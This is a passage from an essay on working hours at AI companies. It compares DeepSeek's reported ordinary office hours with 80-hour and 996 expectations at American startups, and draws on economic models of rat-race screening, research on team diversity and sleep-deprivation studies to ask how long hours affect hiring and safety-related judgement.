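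Liang's remarks would be stronger evidence if he had made them to employees, who would have known at once if he was exaggerating. Investors couldn't easily check. He also told them that keeping the team together was the company's one core interest, and a contented team that goes home on time fits that pitch. But plenty of investors, including Jason Lemkin, like to hear about weekends in the office, so a founder who only wanted to please them might have claimed longer hours.

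Liang gave two reasons for avoiding overtime. The first was that research needs a relaxed environment. Researchers have to be interested enough in a question to keep thinking about it, and Liang thinks they can't explore if someone is pushing them hard. The second was that DeepSeek does very few things, so each person has less to do. It had ignored video generation, a fashionable field, because Liang didn't think it would make models more intelligent. It had left many of its products unfinished, and it sold access to its models without a sales team or customer service.

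Liang also presented the order of DeepSeek's research as one that needs no overtime. Liang wants to teach models to keep learning after their training, then have them help develop their successors, and only then work on robots, when the models could do most of the work. Starting with robots would be exhausting. Elsewhere in the talk, Liang said more bluntly that DeepSeek didn't need overtime because the work wasn't that hard.

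Liang also hopes that assigned work, such as each person's share of a new model, will take up no more than half of an employee's time. In context, he meant the other half, four hours of an eight-hour day, for research that people choose themselves, using the company's chips if they need them. Royle and The Next Web both describe it as time in which people can do whatever they want. A researcher who spends the evening on their own idea may well not call it overtime. DeepSeek's working week could be longer than "no overtime" implies, though the extra hours would be very different from those of someone working to a manager's deadline.

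### Do other accounts support Liang?

Reports of short hours at DeepSeek began before the leak. According to a Chinese report that LabIndex summarised, most employees left the office between 6 and 7 p.m. on weekdays, didn't clock in, and had no deadlines or formal performance reviews. If they arrived between 9 and 10 a.m., they spent roughly 40 to 50 hours a week at the office, including lunch. That is close to the average for Chinese urban employees, though it seems remarkable for the AI industry.

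The same report gave another reason for going home. Liang believes that people can do at most six to eight hours of high-quality work a day, and that tired people make decisions that waste computing power. Suppose a tired researcher starts an experiment on 1,000 chips with the wrong setting and notices three days later. At $2 per chip per hour, the mistake costs $144,000, far more than a few extra evenings of work are likely to be worth. By this reasoning, researchers at OpenAI should go home early too, because they have so many chips each. Xu writes that people at one lab were astonished when the visitors told them roughly how many. Yet a former OpenAI employee described working at least 70 hours most weeks, so either Liang is wrong about the waste or something else keeps people at work.

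Later articles agree with the March report, but they may have copied it, so the three may amount to one original source. In June, 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek首轮融资500亿元，梁文锋个人出资200亿元* (2026) quoted industry insiders who compared DeepSeek to a research institute, where researchers leave soon after six and nobody chases deadlines. In November, 冯's *DeepSeek无人创业* (2026) still described a company with no overtime, no clocking in and no explicit performance reviews, and repeated the argument about tired decisions and wasted chips in nearly the same words. The articles do show that the story was circulating months before Liang spoke to investors.

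For *再次炸场，梁文锋的克制与代价* (2026), China Newsweek interviewed Chi Yu, a doctoral student who became a research intern at DeepSeek in July 2023 and stayed for a year. Chi remembered a small, idealistic team with plenty of computing power for each person. Liang gave Chi the early work on the company's reinforcement-learning software (which trains a model by rewarding good answers), let Chi work independently, and added more people once it worked. Weekly meetings were demanding, and Liang kept asking about technical details. Chi's account supports the claims about autonomy and KPIs, but it isn't about hours, and it describes the company in its first year.

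LabIndex reports that optimists expected DeepSeek's V4 model in mid-February 2026, and it came out in late April. The delay of about two months may also hint that DeepSeek has no firm deadlines. It doesn't prove that the office is relaxed, since Wang had read that the cause was moving the training software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's.

Only *The Lights Never Dim* (2026), an article on an AI news site, flatly contradicts all this. It describes DeepSeek's Beijing office as brightly lit at 2 a.m. and repeats a rumour that the company tacitly expects 100 hours a week. Its main source is the owner of a scalp-massage business near the Hangzhou headquarters, who stays open until 9:30 p.m. for employees about to start a "second shift". The article names no employees. It also contrasts DeepSeek with a "sustainable pace" at OpenAI and Google, which is hard to reconcile with the weeks of 80 hours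 or more that people there have described.

Even so, the lights may have been on. Without a time clock, some people will choose to work at night. January was also a few months before V4, and the company was already sending a small version to outside developers, so part of the team may have been in a sprint. Both explanations are consistent with a report that most people leave by seven, but a 100-hour week is not.

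I think most DeepSeek staff probably worked something like ordinary office hours until at least early 2026. Several similar reports and a founder's own description support this, and only an anonymous rumour contradicts it. Several researchers have since left for Xiaomi, Tencent and ByteDance. If any of them publicly compared the hours, that would be stronger evidence than all of the reports above.

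### Will DeepSeek's hours last?

Liang's explanation depends on DeepSeek doing very few things, and it now does more. In June it announced that it was trying to at least double every department, and advertised 33 kinds of job. The head of its agent-software team advertised about 150 positions in September, according to 冯. The entire company had only about 200 people in March. In October, DeepSeek merged that team with its website and app teams to form a product department, and began urgently hiring product managers.

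Its money used to come from High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund, so no outside investor could ask when the next model was coming. 虎嗅网 credits High-Flyer with making the research-institute atmosphere possible. The company took outside money in mid-2026, when its first funding round raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), including 20 billion from Liang. A second round, of more than 100 billion yuan, was nearly complete in November, and 冯 reports that the company could list on the Shanghai stock exchange in 2027.

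Liang kept control of the company, so investors can't simply order longer days. A larger staff might shorten them, if the work grows more slowly than the headcount. But a product with paying customers needs someone to answer when it breaks at night, and the public will expect quarterly results from a listed company. The Next Web called it an open question whether the arrangement would survive. 冯's November article is too general to show whether the new product staff work the same hours as the researchers.

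### Do American companies now ask for more?

| Who | Hours a week | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Employees of Chinese urban enterprises | About 48 | Official average |
| Most DeepSeek staff | Roughly 40 to 50 | Estimate from leaving times (LabIndex) |
| ByteDance engineers | 70 to 80 | Second-hand report (LabIndex) |
| DeepSeek, according to rumour | 100 | No named source (*The Lights Never Dim*) |
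| Cognition, San Francisco | More than 80 | Company's stated expectation |
| Top researchers at the biggest American labs | 80 to 100 | Interviews |

Many engineers at Chinese internet companies probably work 996, and perhaps some teams at Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax do too, but DeepSeek, the lab the other Chinese labs respect most for its research, does not. Even at ByteDance, the second-hand figure for working hours is no higher than what former employees report from OpenAI.

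Some American startups now openly demand more than 996. Cognition's 80-hour week is eight hours longer than the Chinese schedule, and Icon's founder preferred seven days a week to six. Some investors encourage this. Royle quotes Harry Stebbings, founder of the venture fund 20VC, who told European founders that "7 days a week is the required velocity to win right now". Martin Mignot of Index Ventures called 996 the new standard for startups.

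Part of the contrast comes from the law. A founder in San Francisco can attract recruits by posting on social media that employees are expected to work 80 hours a week, but a founder in Beijing who did the same would be publicizing a violation of labor law. Public statements may therefore overstate how much Americans work and understate how much Chinese employees do. According to Royle, some tech companies are considering writing 996 into their employment contracts. An employee in China could take such a contract to arbitration.

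## Whom do these schedules bring in, and whom do they keep out?

A company that demands a 72-hour week is also screening applicants, as economists call it, because some will refuse the hours. Employers have a reason to screen this way, since they learn little from interviews about how hard someone will work a year later. But people refuse long hours for many reasons, and a company may lose applicants it would have been glad to hire.

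### The rat race

The economist George Akerlof (1976), in *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race and Other Woeful Tales*, imagined a production line whose workers share the reward for their output. Rebitzer and Taylor retell the example in a survey of research on pay and motivation. Some of the workers like to work hard and others don't, but the employer can't tell them apart, so everyone earns the same. This benefits the slower workers at the expense of the rest. The employer therefore runs the line uncomfortably fast. The hard workers dislike the speed but put up with it, while the others dislike it so much that they stay away. No employer can profitably slow the line alone, because slower workers from everywhere else would apply.

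Akerlof studied what happens when people lack good information and judge by signs that are easy to observe. The 2009 reprint of the essay calls these signs "indicators" and treats them as a cause of distorted markets. Working hours are an obvious indicator, because a founder who can't judge an engineer's commitment can still see who is at a desk at 9 p.m.

Suppose an AI startup interviews two kinds of engineer and can't tell which is which. Committed engineers are worth $2,000 a week more to the company than the others for reasons unrelated to their hours, perhaps because they fix problems nobody asked them to fix. Each weekly hour beyond 40 produces $40, but costs a committed engineer $50 in tiredness and lost free time and the others $100. Companies compete for staff, so they pay out everything their engineers produce.

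If only committed engineers apply, a job with *x* hours beyond the usual 40 pays 2,000 + 40*x* dollars more than an ordinary one. The extra hours cost other engineers the equivalent of 100*x* dollars, so they stay away once that exceeds the extra pay, at 33⅓ extra hours. The week therefore settles at a little over 73 hours.

| Hours a week | Extra pay | Left for a committed engineer after the cost of the hours | Left for another engineer |
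|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 50 | $2,400 | $1,900 | $1,400 |
| 60 | $2,800 | $1,800 | $800 |
| 70 | $3,200 | $1,700 | $200 |
| 73⅓ | $3,333 | $1,667 | $0 |
| 80 | $3,600 | $1,600 | −$400 |

Each extra hour produces $40 but costs even a committed engineer $50, so that engineer loses $333 a week on the extra hours. These hours are useful only because they keep the other engineers out.

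A rival can't easily lure committed engineers away with shorter hours. If it offers 60 hours and half of its recruits are uncommitted, the average recruit is worth only $1,800 more than an ordinary worker, $1,000 for commitment and $800 for the extra hours. A committed engineer who earns that $1,800 and bears $1,000 of extra cost keeps $800, less than the $1,667 they would keep at 73 hours.

The race to longer hours can continue even if few engineers need screening out. If nine in ten engineers were committed and every company went back to 40 hours, all the engineers could earn an extra $1,800, and the committed ones would be $133 a week better off than at 73 hours. But a company that switched alone would first attract uncommitted engineers, who would gain $1,800 by moving there, while committed engineers would gain only $133. Rebitzer and Taylor make the same point about the production line.

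The waste in this example depends on the assumption that an extra hour produces less than it costs. If it produced $60, committed engineers would choose long hours anyway. Founders who demand 72-hour weeks presumably believe that an extra hour is worth more than it costs.

The result also changes if the $100 reflects childcare. Suppose the engineers who refuse have to be home at six, and are as able and committed as everyone else. The 73-hour week still keeps them out, but the $2,000 difference disappears, and the company is sorting people by how much free time they have. It may go on believing the filter works, because its recruits all work hard and it never sees what the parents would have done. A rival could profit by hiring the parents for 40 hours a week, but it would first have to realise that other companies underrate them.

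### Evidence from law firms

Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996), in *Rat Race Redux*, looked for a rat race in large American law firms. These firms hire young lawyers as salaried associates and later promote some of them to partner. Partners own the firm and, in the model, share its profits equally. In a firm of 50 partners, a partner who works an hour that earns the firm $500 therefore receives only $10 of it, and so has little financial reason to work that hour. Partners want to promote people who will work long hours anyway, but they can't easily identify them, so associates prove themselves by working long hours for years.

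The two kinds of lawyer in this model are equally productive and differ only in how long they like to work. A startup has a similar problem if it pays people partly in shares. An engineer who owns 0.5% of the company gets $5 of each $1,000 of value they create by working on a Saturday, so the founder may prefer to hire someone who would work that day anyway.

Landers and colleagues surveyed lawyers at two large firms on the East Coast. Most associates wanted shorter hours and would have accepted a correspondingly lower salary, but their willingness to cut back depended on what the other associates did. A rat race would produce this pattern, whereas people who simply enjoyed the work or needed the money would have less reason to care about their colleagues' hours.

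The partners put the quality of an associate's work first and willingness to work hard second, according to *Rat Race*, Bleakley's (1997) summary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. About a third of them considered hours a very important sign of quality. But the associates believed that hours mattered most for promotion. If AI companies are similar, people may work longer than their bosses require because they misjudge what their bosses notice.

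The survey covered two firms three decades ago, and it recorded what lawyers said they wanted, which may differ from what they would do if offered the choice. It also can't show whether the people who avoided these firms were worse lawyers. An associate might worry about being the only one to leave early because associates compete for promotion, even if they have no hidden differences for the firm to discover.

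Barlevy and Neal (2017), in *Allocating Effort and Talent in Professional Labor Markets*, instead treat a lawyer's early years as an audition. In their model, neither young lawyers nor their firms know at first who has the skills to be a partner. Heavy workloads help them find out sooner, because a lawyer who does more tasks gives the firm more to judge. Barlevy and Neal point out that in the earlier model every associate eventually becomes a partner, though real firms dismiss many. They also found that lawyers with about ten years' experience worked considerably fewer hours after leaving the partnership track, even though their hourly pay often rose. We would expect this drop in hours if they had been working long hours to audition for partnership.

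*Does Workplace Competition Increase Labor Supply?* (Miller, Petrie and Segal, 2019) tested whether competition can lengthen hours without any screening. Students were hired for $25 to try out a computer program in groups of four. Each had to work for ten minutes and could stay for up to 40. Some groups learned after they arrived that their most productive member would win another $30. Without the prize, 7% of students stayed the full 40 minutes. With it, 55% did, and total effort rose by more than 80%. The students couldn't have chosen the job because of the prize, and the job had no future prospects, so they had no reason to impress an employer.

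The students in the experiment were ordinary recruits who stayed longer because of a prize, so long hours alone don't prove that a company has selected unusual people, although 40 minutes' work is very different from a career. Paying the students for each unit of work had about the same effect, so the competition itself may not have been essential. At OpenAI, where a former employee described cut-throat performance reviews, the reviews may keep people at work who would leave earlier elsewhere.

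### How AI startups use hours in hiring

Some startups screen openly for people willing to work long hours. Rilla's 2025 advertisement told people not to apply unless they were excited about working about 70 hours a week in person (Fortune, 2025). The post was for a software engineer on $200,000 to $300,000 a year, according to *What Is 996?* (Shibu, 2025). Mercor, which uses AI to match people with jobs, advertised a role with a non-negotiable six-day week. Shibu also reports that some Silicon Valley employers ask applicants at interview whether they are open to working 72 hours a week.

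Sonatic offered housing and a dating subscription with its seven-day week. Its chief executive thought the company was more likely to succeed "when everyone is focused on the mission together", Axios reported. The hours are a way to get the kind of group the founder wants. Rilla's chief executive gives a different reason for paying staff to live near the office, saying it helps them stay in a state of flow, according to Stan.

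Corgi, a startup that insures other startups, advertised for salespeople to work seven days a week. In the advertisement, quoted in QOSHE's *‘Work Hard, Play Hard’ Is Over* (2026), the company disregarded applicants' background and years of experience as long as they had "the drive to execute". A company that hired engineers this way might find some talented people whom other employers overlook, but it would have little idea whether any of them had seen a product go badly wrong.

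Companies can use long hours to filter the people they already employ. After Cognition bought Windsurf in 2025, it told Windsurf's staff to work 80 hours a week or find another job, according to the headline of *This AI Company Is Telling Employees to Work 80 Hours a Week* (Urdiales Antelo, 2025). It also offered buyouts to anyone who preferred to leave. A company learns more about those who stay when it offers a buyout, because they are turning down money as well as free time. But buyouts also attract people who have another job waiting, and these may be the most capable.

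Demanding the hours in writing could put off the people the company wants. In *Originated in China, the “996” schedule of working 9am-9pm* (Garfinkle, 2025), Atli Thorkelsson, who helps startups backed by the investment firm Redpoint with recruiting, said that top performers probably work six days a week anyway but don't necessarily want an interviewer to state it as an expectation. Jen Holmstrom of Notable Capital, another investor, thought that founders who wanted 996 clauses in contracts were trying to convey how intense the company is. In Akerlof's model, committed workers accept the fast line because it pays more. But someone who already works 72 hours a week out of interest may resent a contract that requires it and go to a company that doesn't.

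It is hard to know how common such advertisements are. The commercial job board Fast AI Startup Jobs used a language model to count them in *The 996 Question*, which classed 1,338 of 28,406 openings in August 2026 (4.7%) as demanding long hours or an intense pace. The count includes advertisements that mention only an intense pace, so the share that ask for 70 hours must be smaller. The board did not report any check of the model's accuracy, but the model classed 19 of Rilla's 24 openings and 24 of Cognition's 77 as intense, which is consistent with what the two companies have said publicly.

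The board also found such language in 7.3% of advertisements from companies at about their third round of investment, compared with 1.9% from the more mature companies it classed as growth-stage. It attributes the difference to lawyers and personnel departments at larger companies, who remove these phrases. The hours may stay the same, in which case applicants find out after they have joined, and those who can't or won't work them leave.

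### Experience and age

In June 2026, *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, compared technical vacancies at six Chinese companies with those at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The American labs required 5.5 years of experience on average and the Chinese ones 1.6. These are the best data on what AI companies ask for, and they don't fit the pattern that might be expected if long hours mainly attract people with few commitments, in which the companies with the longest weeks would hire the least experienced staff.

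The size of the gap in required experience depends on how one treats postings that state no requirement. Among postings that gave a figure, the Chinese average was 3.4 years. The lower Chinese average, 1.6 years, is consistent with this only if roughly half the postings behind it count as requiring no experience. Wu and colleagues' notes describe two different ways of treating postings without a stated requirement, so the 1.6 is less reliable than the American average of 5.5. The American labs asked for more experience on either measure.

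These are the minimum requirements in advertisements, and the people hired may have much more experience or, if a lab makes an exception for a brilliant applicant, less. But the comparison shows that required experience does not always fall as hours rise. Some top researchers work 80 to 100 hours a week at American labs that ask for years of experience. DeepSeek's staff apparently go home at about seven, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, says the company hires on ability rather than experience.

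Policy explains some of the difference. Chinese ministries press universities and companies to recruit on campus, and Wu and colleagues found that campus postings made up nearly 20% of the Chinese labs' open engineering jobs. ByteDance has a programme for students and recent graduates, Top Seed. Wu and colleagues note that such recruiting might break American discrimination law. Advertising a 70-hour week probably also discourages some older applicants, even though the advertisement doesn't mention age.

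Chinese labs also give students real responsibility before they graduate. DeepSeek did this with Chi Yu, a former intern, and Nathan Lambert met students on core teams during the 2026 tour. Interns have fewer family obligations than most senior engineers and may bring a fresh view of the problem. They also have an unusual reason to be agreeable, since the person whose plan they criticise may decide whether they get a job. Nothing in Chi's account suggests that this silenced anyone, but it is only one former intern's account.

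American startups do seem to have young founders. Sonatic's was 21, and Axios describes many of the others as in their twenties, with older people in the industry "a bit more chill". Thorkelsson expects growth to limit the schedule. People in their early twenties can plausibly agree to six days a week in the office, but a company with a couple of hundred employees needs experienced managers and other specialists, many of whom won't. On this view, the youngest companies have the longest hours partly because they haven't yet needed to hire people who would refuse them.

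### Caregiving

Research on women's careers shows how long hours affect parents. Claudia Goldin, the Harvard economist and 2023 Nobel laureate, calls jobs "greedy" when they pay disproportionately well for long or unpredictable hours. A couple with children can earn more if one of them takes the greedy job and the other is available at home, and the one at home is usually the woman. In *Women Did Everything Right. Then Work Got 'Greedy.'* (2019), the journalist Claire Cain Miller described two lawyers who met at university and both joined big firms. Ten years later they were married, and she was working 21 hours a week as a lawyer for New York City.

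In an interview with Gavett (2021), Goldin said that such women work for smaller law and accounting firms, as adjuncts rather than tenure-track professors, and in personnel departments rather than investment banks. Most of them still work, so an employer that wanted them could find them.

In *Overwork and the Slow Convergence in the Gender Gap in Wages* (2014), Youngjoo Cha and Kim Weeden studied American pay from 1979 to 2009. They defined overwork as 50 or more hours a week, compared with 72 on a 996 schedule, and found that hourly pay had risen faster for people who overworked than for those who worked ordinary weeks. Because men were more likely to overwork, this widened the wage gap between men and women by about a tenth of its total, enough to offset the narrowing effect of women's gains in education.

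Cha's earlier study, *Overwork and the Persistence of Gender Segregation in Occupations* (2013), followed individuals over time. Mothers in male-dominated occupations were more likely to leave them if they worked 50 hours or more a week. Cha found no such effect for men or for women without children, which makes it hard to argue that women in general dislike these jobs. Software engineering is male-dominated, but neither study looked at AI companies, where higher pay might let some parents buy more childcare.

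Childcare can't be the whole explanation. In Miller and colleagues' experiment, every student had set aside more time than the job could take, yet men worked longer than women when the prize was $30. The difference disappeared when the prize was $15 or when students were paid by results.

Goldin was more optimistic by 2022, telling O'Connor (2022), in *Claudia Goldin*, that greedy work had become less greedy. Startups that insist on six days in the office are moving in the opposite direction. Their schedules also exclude people the research on mothers doesn't cover, such as people with chronic illnesses and observant Jews who can't work on Saturdays.

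Rigid schedules can be a problem even if the average person does not work too much. In *Labor, Leisure, and Law*, Kovvali and Masur (2025) argue that many occupations, such as elite corporate law, offer only one schedule. Some people then leave fields in which they would have succeeded, while others stay and work more than they want to. An AI company might lose someone who would have run its safety evaluations.

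### Leaving and pretending

People who accept long hours may later leave or quietly stop working them. Erin Reid studied those who quietly cut back in *Embracing, Passing, Revealing, and the Ideal Worker Image* (2015), based on more than 100 interviews at a consulting firm that expected its staff to be always available. Some consultants did work that way. Others arranged lighter weeks without telling anyone, for example by finding clients close to home, while their managers assumed they were working long hours. About 31% of the men and 11% of the women in the records Reid examined did this.

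Consultants who pretended to work the long hours got performance reviews as good as those of colleagues who worked them, while those who openly asked for lighter schedules got worse ones. So the firm rewarded the appearance of devotion, and the extra hours apparently added little that managers could see. The firm also learned nothing from the pretenders about whether the job could take less time, since they had good reason to hide how little they worked compared with their colleagues.

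Faking long hours is harder at a startup that wants everyone in one room until 9 p.m. and pays them to live nearby, but people can still sit at a desk without doing much. A founder who looks around at 8:30 p.m. can't tell who is thinking and who is waiting for someone else to leave. Axios cites the computer scientist Cal Newport, who calls it "pseudo-productivity" when companies judge work by visible activity.

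Open departures are easier to observe but hard to interpret. A few senior people left AI companies in 2026 for health reasons, but people with 40-hour jobs fall ill too, and health can be a polite explanation for a departure with other causes. These cases would be stronger evidence about working hours if leaders of AI companies left for their health more often than people of the same age at calmer firms.

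If people who find the pace intolerable keep leaving, the company will increasingly be made up of people who find it normal, even if it never screened for that in interviews.

### Do similar people make worse decisions together?

Hiring people for their willingness to work long hours probably makes a group more alike in some respects, such as how much of their lives they give to work. Research on teams is mixed on whether such a group deliberates worse.

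Samuel Sommers, in *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making* (2006), had 29 mock juries discuss the trial of a black defendant. Racially mixed juries covered a wider range of information than all-white ones, and their white members made fewer factual errors, so the improvement didn't come only from black jurors adding what they knew. The white jurors seem to have prepared more carefully because there were black jurors in the group.

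Katherine Phillips, Katie Liljenquist and Margaret Neale found something similar in *Is the Pain Worth the Gain?* (2009). Groups of three students from the same fraternity or sorority tried to solve a murder mystery, and a fourth person joined them partway through. Of the groups whose newcomer came from their own house, 29% named the right suspect, compared with 60% of the groups joined by an outsider. The groups with outsiders were less confident in their answers and thought the discussion had gone worse. A startup that judged its meetings by how smoothly they went would therefore prefer the groups that were less often right.

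These experiments lasted about an hour and involved strangers or students. The advantage mostly fades in real teams. Günter Stahl and colleagues combined 108 studies in *Unraveling the Effects of Cultural Diversity in Teams* (2010) and found no overall effect of cultural diversity on performance. Diverse teams were more creative but had more conflict and less cohesion. Suzanne Bell and colleagues found a small benefit from mixing professional backgrounds, and little or none from mixing ages, in another meta-analysis, *Getting Specific About Demographic Diversity Variable and Team Performance Relationships* (2011).

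Performance in these studies usually means output or managers' ratings, and a team can score well on both while ignoring a rare danger. So finding no average effect isn't reassuring about risk, but it does rule out the claim that every group of similar people will decide badly.

Differences of opinion affect group decisions more directly. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave each member of a group different facts about job candidates, so that only a group that pooled them could see which candidate was best. Groups that disagreed at the start chose better than groups that agreed, even when no member had favoured the right candidate at first. Disagreement made them share more of what they knew and discuss it longer.

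For an AI company, it matters most whether hiring for long hours excludes people who disagree about risk. The age of the staff is a poor guide to this, because young employees may be sceptical of the whole enterprise and older founders may think of nothing else. DeepSeek, for example, hires young people, but Liang wants them to spend half their time on questions they choose themselves.

A 72-hour week seems to select for single-mindedness, but the effect on deliberation depends on what people are single-minded about. Some engineers accept the hours because they expect to get rich, or because they believe their company must reach powerful AI first. Both groups have a reason to resist delays. Others work just as long because they are frightened of what AI could do and want to test it properly, and a company that hired only for willingness to work long hours would take them too.

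## What do long hours and lost sleep do to judgement?

Sleep researchers have kept volunteers awake for days, or limited them to a few hours in bed each night, and measured how well they could think. The results apply to AI companies only if people there lose a similar amount of sleep, a condition that arguments about 996 often leave out. The average person on a 72-hour week probably loses much less sleep than the volunteers did, though some people in 90-hour sprints may come close.

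### How much sleep a long week costs

In *Sleep and the Allocation of Time*, the economists Biddle and Hamermesh (1989) used household surveys and data from 12 countries to estimate that each extra hour of work reduced sleep by roughly 10 minutes and waking activities other than work by about 50. By this estimate, a 996 week, which is 32 hours longer than a 40-hour week, reduces sleep by 5 hours 20 minutes, or 46 minutes a night. Someone who would otherwise sleep eight hours gets about seven and a quarter. A 90-hour week reduces sleep by 71 minutes a night, which leaves the same person with about 6 hours 50 minutes.

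This estimate may be too low for very long weeks, because few people in ordinary surveys work even 72 hours. It implies that someone working 90 hours has a little over four waking hours a day for everything else, which may not be enough for a person with children or a long commute.

Surveys also suggest that long hours shorten sleep for some people but not for most. According to *QuickStats* (2024), from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 29% of Americans who worked up to 40 hours a week in 2022 slept less than seven hours a night, compared with 48% of those who worked more than 60. So about half of those working the longest hours still slept seven hours or more. People who naturally sleep little may also be more willing to take such jobs, in which case long hours explain less than the full 19-point difference.

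PRB's *In the Battle for Time, Exercise Beats Sleep for American Adults* summarises research by Patrick Krueger and colleagues, who found that people who worked longer hours slept less. Beyond about 40 hours a week, however, extra work was no longer linked to less exercise. People can go for a run at lunchtime, but they can't easily sleep during the working day.

Start times also affect sleep. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine reported on time diaries from 124,517 Americans, in which people who started work between 9 and 10 a.m. slept 7.29 hours on average and those who started by 6 a.m. slept 6. A 996 schedule, which starts at 9 a.m., is better for sleep than many nursing or factory shifts with a shorter week. A startup that keeps people until 2 a.m. before a launch and expects them back at 9 is much worse for sleep, even if it does so only a few times a year.

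Most people also sleep unevenly over the week. Guang Chen of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health found full-time workers slept 7.8 hours on workdays and 9.6 on days off, according to Safety+Health's *Time spent at work typically exceeds time spent sleeping*. If the person on a 996 schedule sleeps 9.6 hours on the one day off, they average about 6 hours 50 minutes on the other six nights.

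### Two weeks of short nights

Hans Van Dongen and colleagues published the best-known experiment on sleep restriction in 2003. They randomly assigned 35 healthy adults to four, six or eight hours in bed for 14 nights in a laboratory, and kept a separate group awake for three nights. In a standard test for such experiments, usually ten minutes long, people press a button whenever a symbol appears on a blank screen. A response slower than half a second counts as a lapse.

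People who spent four or six hours in bed each night performed steadily worse over two weeks. By the end, the six-hour group had about as many lapses as people who had missed one night's sleep, according to soon.works' *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?*. The figure of two nights often given in popular accounts was the upper limit for everyone who spent six hours or less in bed.

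The volunteers rated themselves much sleepier after the first short nights, but their ratings then rose only slightly while their performance kept falling. The ratings didn't differ clearly between people who spent four hours a night in bed and those who spent six. An engineer in the third week of a sprint may therefore feel no worse than in the first and wrongly conclude that they have adapted.

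Van Dongen and colleagues also found that lapses rose almost in proportion to the total time people had spent awake beyond 15.84 hours a day. Assuming people sleep the same amount every night, we can therefore compare the laboratory groups with the estimates for long working weeks.

| Sleep per night | Hours awake beyond 15.84 each day | Total after 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours (40-hour week) | 0.2 | 2 |
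| 7 hours 14 minutes (996) | 0.9 | 13 |
| 6 hours 49 minutes (90-hour week) | 1.3 | 19 |
| 6 hours (laboratory) | 2.2 | 30 |
| 4 hours (laboratory) | 4.2 | 58 |

By this measure, a typical 996 worker accumulates less than half the deficit of the six-hour group. This estimate is uncertain because the 15.84-hour threshold has a standard error of 0.73 hours, nearly as large as the 996 worker's daily excess. Individuals also vary widely around the average. Someone who needs nine hours of sleep and gets six is worse off than the table suggests, while some people on the schedule sleep as much as before.

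Another experiment, *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003), included a group closer to these estimates, in which 16 of the 66 volunteers spent seven hours in bed each night for a week. They became somewhat slower on the attention test, then levelled off, whereas people who spent three hours in bed kept getting worse. Seven-hour nights seem to impair attention, but only to a limited extent.

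A free Sunday may make up for some effects of a week of short sleep better than others. *Dynamics of recovery sleep from chronic sleep restriction* discusses an experiment in which Banks and colleagues gave volunteers five nights of four hours in bed and then one recovery night of up to ten hours. Longer recovery nights made people better at staying awake and working through simple problems quickly, but their attention, mood and sleepiness didn't improve in the same way. A 2025 experiment on repeated weeks of short sleep, *Changes in sleep architecture during recurrent cycles of sleep restriction*, had more encouraging results. Young adults' sleep patterns returned to normal after one or two eight-hour nights, though this doesn't guarantee that their thinking did too.

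### Attention and reasoning

The button test is dull and unlike the work people do at AI companies. Lim and Dinges (2010), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables*, asked whether sleep loss harms other kinds of thinking as much. They pooled 70 articles, with 147 sets of data, in which healthy adults had stayed awake for one to two days. To compare different tests, they divided the change in performance by the usual spread of people's scores.

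| Kind of task | Effect of one to two days awake |
|---|---|
| Lapses in simple attention | −0.76 |
| Working memory, accuracy | −0.56 |
| Complex attention, accuracy | −0.48 |
| Short-term memory, recall | −0.38 |
| Mental processing, speed | −0.30 |
| Reasoning, accuracy | −0.13 (not significant) |

An effect of −0.76 would put the average sleepless person at about the 22nd percentile of rested people, while an effect of −0.13 would put them at about the 45th. Lim and Dinges cautioned that they may have missed a modest effect on reasoning because there were few studies of it. *Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance* reported a similar pattern, with both repeated short nights and a whole night awake doing more harm to alertness and sustained attention than to working memory.

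One explanation is that interesting tasks keep people alert. If so, tired researchers may do fairly well on the problems they enjoy and badly on tedious ones. Some safety work is tedious. Someone checking a model before release may read 500 transcripts of good behaviour to find three of bad behaviour. A lapse of attention there could matter as much as a mistake in reasoning.

Lim and Dinges left studies of decision-making out of their meta-analysis because the tests differed too much to combine. Many of these studies used complicated, realistic scenarios, which are harder to compare but closer to the choices a company makes. The meta-analysis therefore doesn't show that tired people make sound decisions, even though their scores on reasoning tests held up.

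### Changing one's mind

Ten years earlier, Harrison and Horne had reviewed the evidence in *The impact of sleep deprivation on decision making* (2000). They concluded that after short-term sleep loss, people can still solve logical problems with clear rules, apparently because they find them interesting and try harder. Sleep-deprived people do worse when something unexpected happens, or when they have to think of a new approach, revise a plan, ignore distractions or communicate well.

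Paul Whitney and colleagues at Washington State University tested part of this idea in *Feedback Blunting* (2015). They randomly assigned 13 of 26 adults to stay awake for 62 hours while the others slept normally. Everyone then saw a series of numbers and had less than a second to decide whether to respond to each one. They won pretend money for responding to some numbers and lost it for responding to others, and had to learn which were which from the results. Partway through, the researchers swapped the two sets without warning.

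According to Ferguson, in the university's account of the experiment, *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*, rested people worked out the change within 8 to 16 numbers. The sleepless people had almost no success even after 40. They also sweated less in response to wins and losses, which suggests that the results affected them less emotionally. Lapses of attention couldn't explain the difference, and the sleepless group did about as well as the rested group on a separate memory test.

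This kind of failure matters more for decisions about risk than slow reactions do. Deciding whether to release a model takes days or weeks, so it matters little if an engineer takes slightly longer to read a chart. But a team usually starts with a plan to release, and a safety evaluation is wasted if people understand a bad result and stick to the plan anyway.

Sleep-deprived people may not feel confused when they fail to account for new information, because they can still argue logically from their original assumptions. A tired manager may make a coherent case for launching on Thursday that would have been right before Tuesday's test results came in. Colleagues could normally point out the error, but they may be just as tired if they work the same long hours.

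Sixty-two hours without sleep is far beyond any normal working week, but a follow-up experiment found a similar problem after 30.5 hours. *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating* (Jeryl Lim, Bennett and Drummond, 2025) reports that result. The paper's own experiment is more relevant to long working weeks, because it restricted people's sleep for a week while they slept at home. Thirty-six adults spent nine hours in bed each night for seven nights and five hours for another seven, in random order. According to activity trackers, they slept about eight hours and just under five hours a night, respectively.

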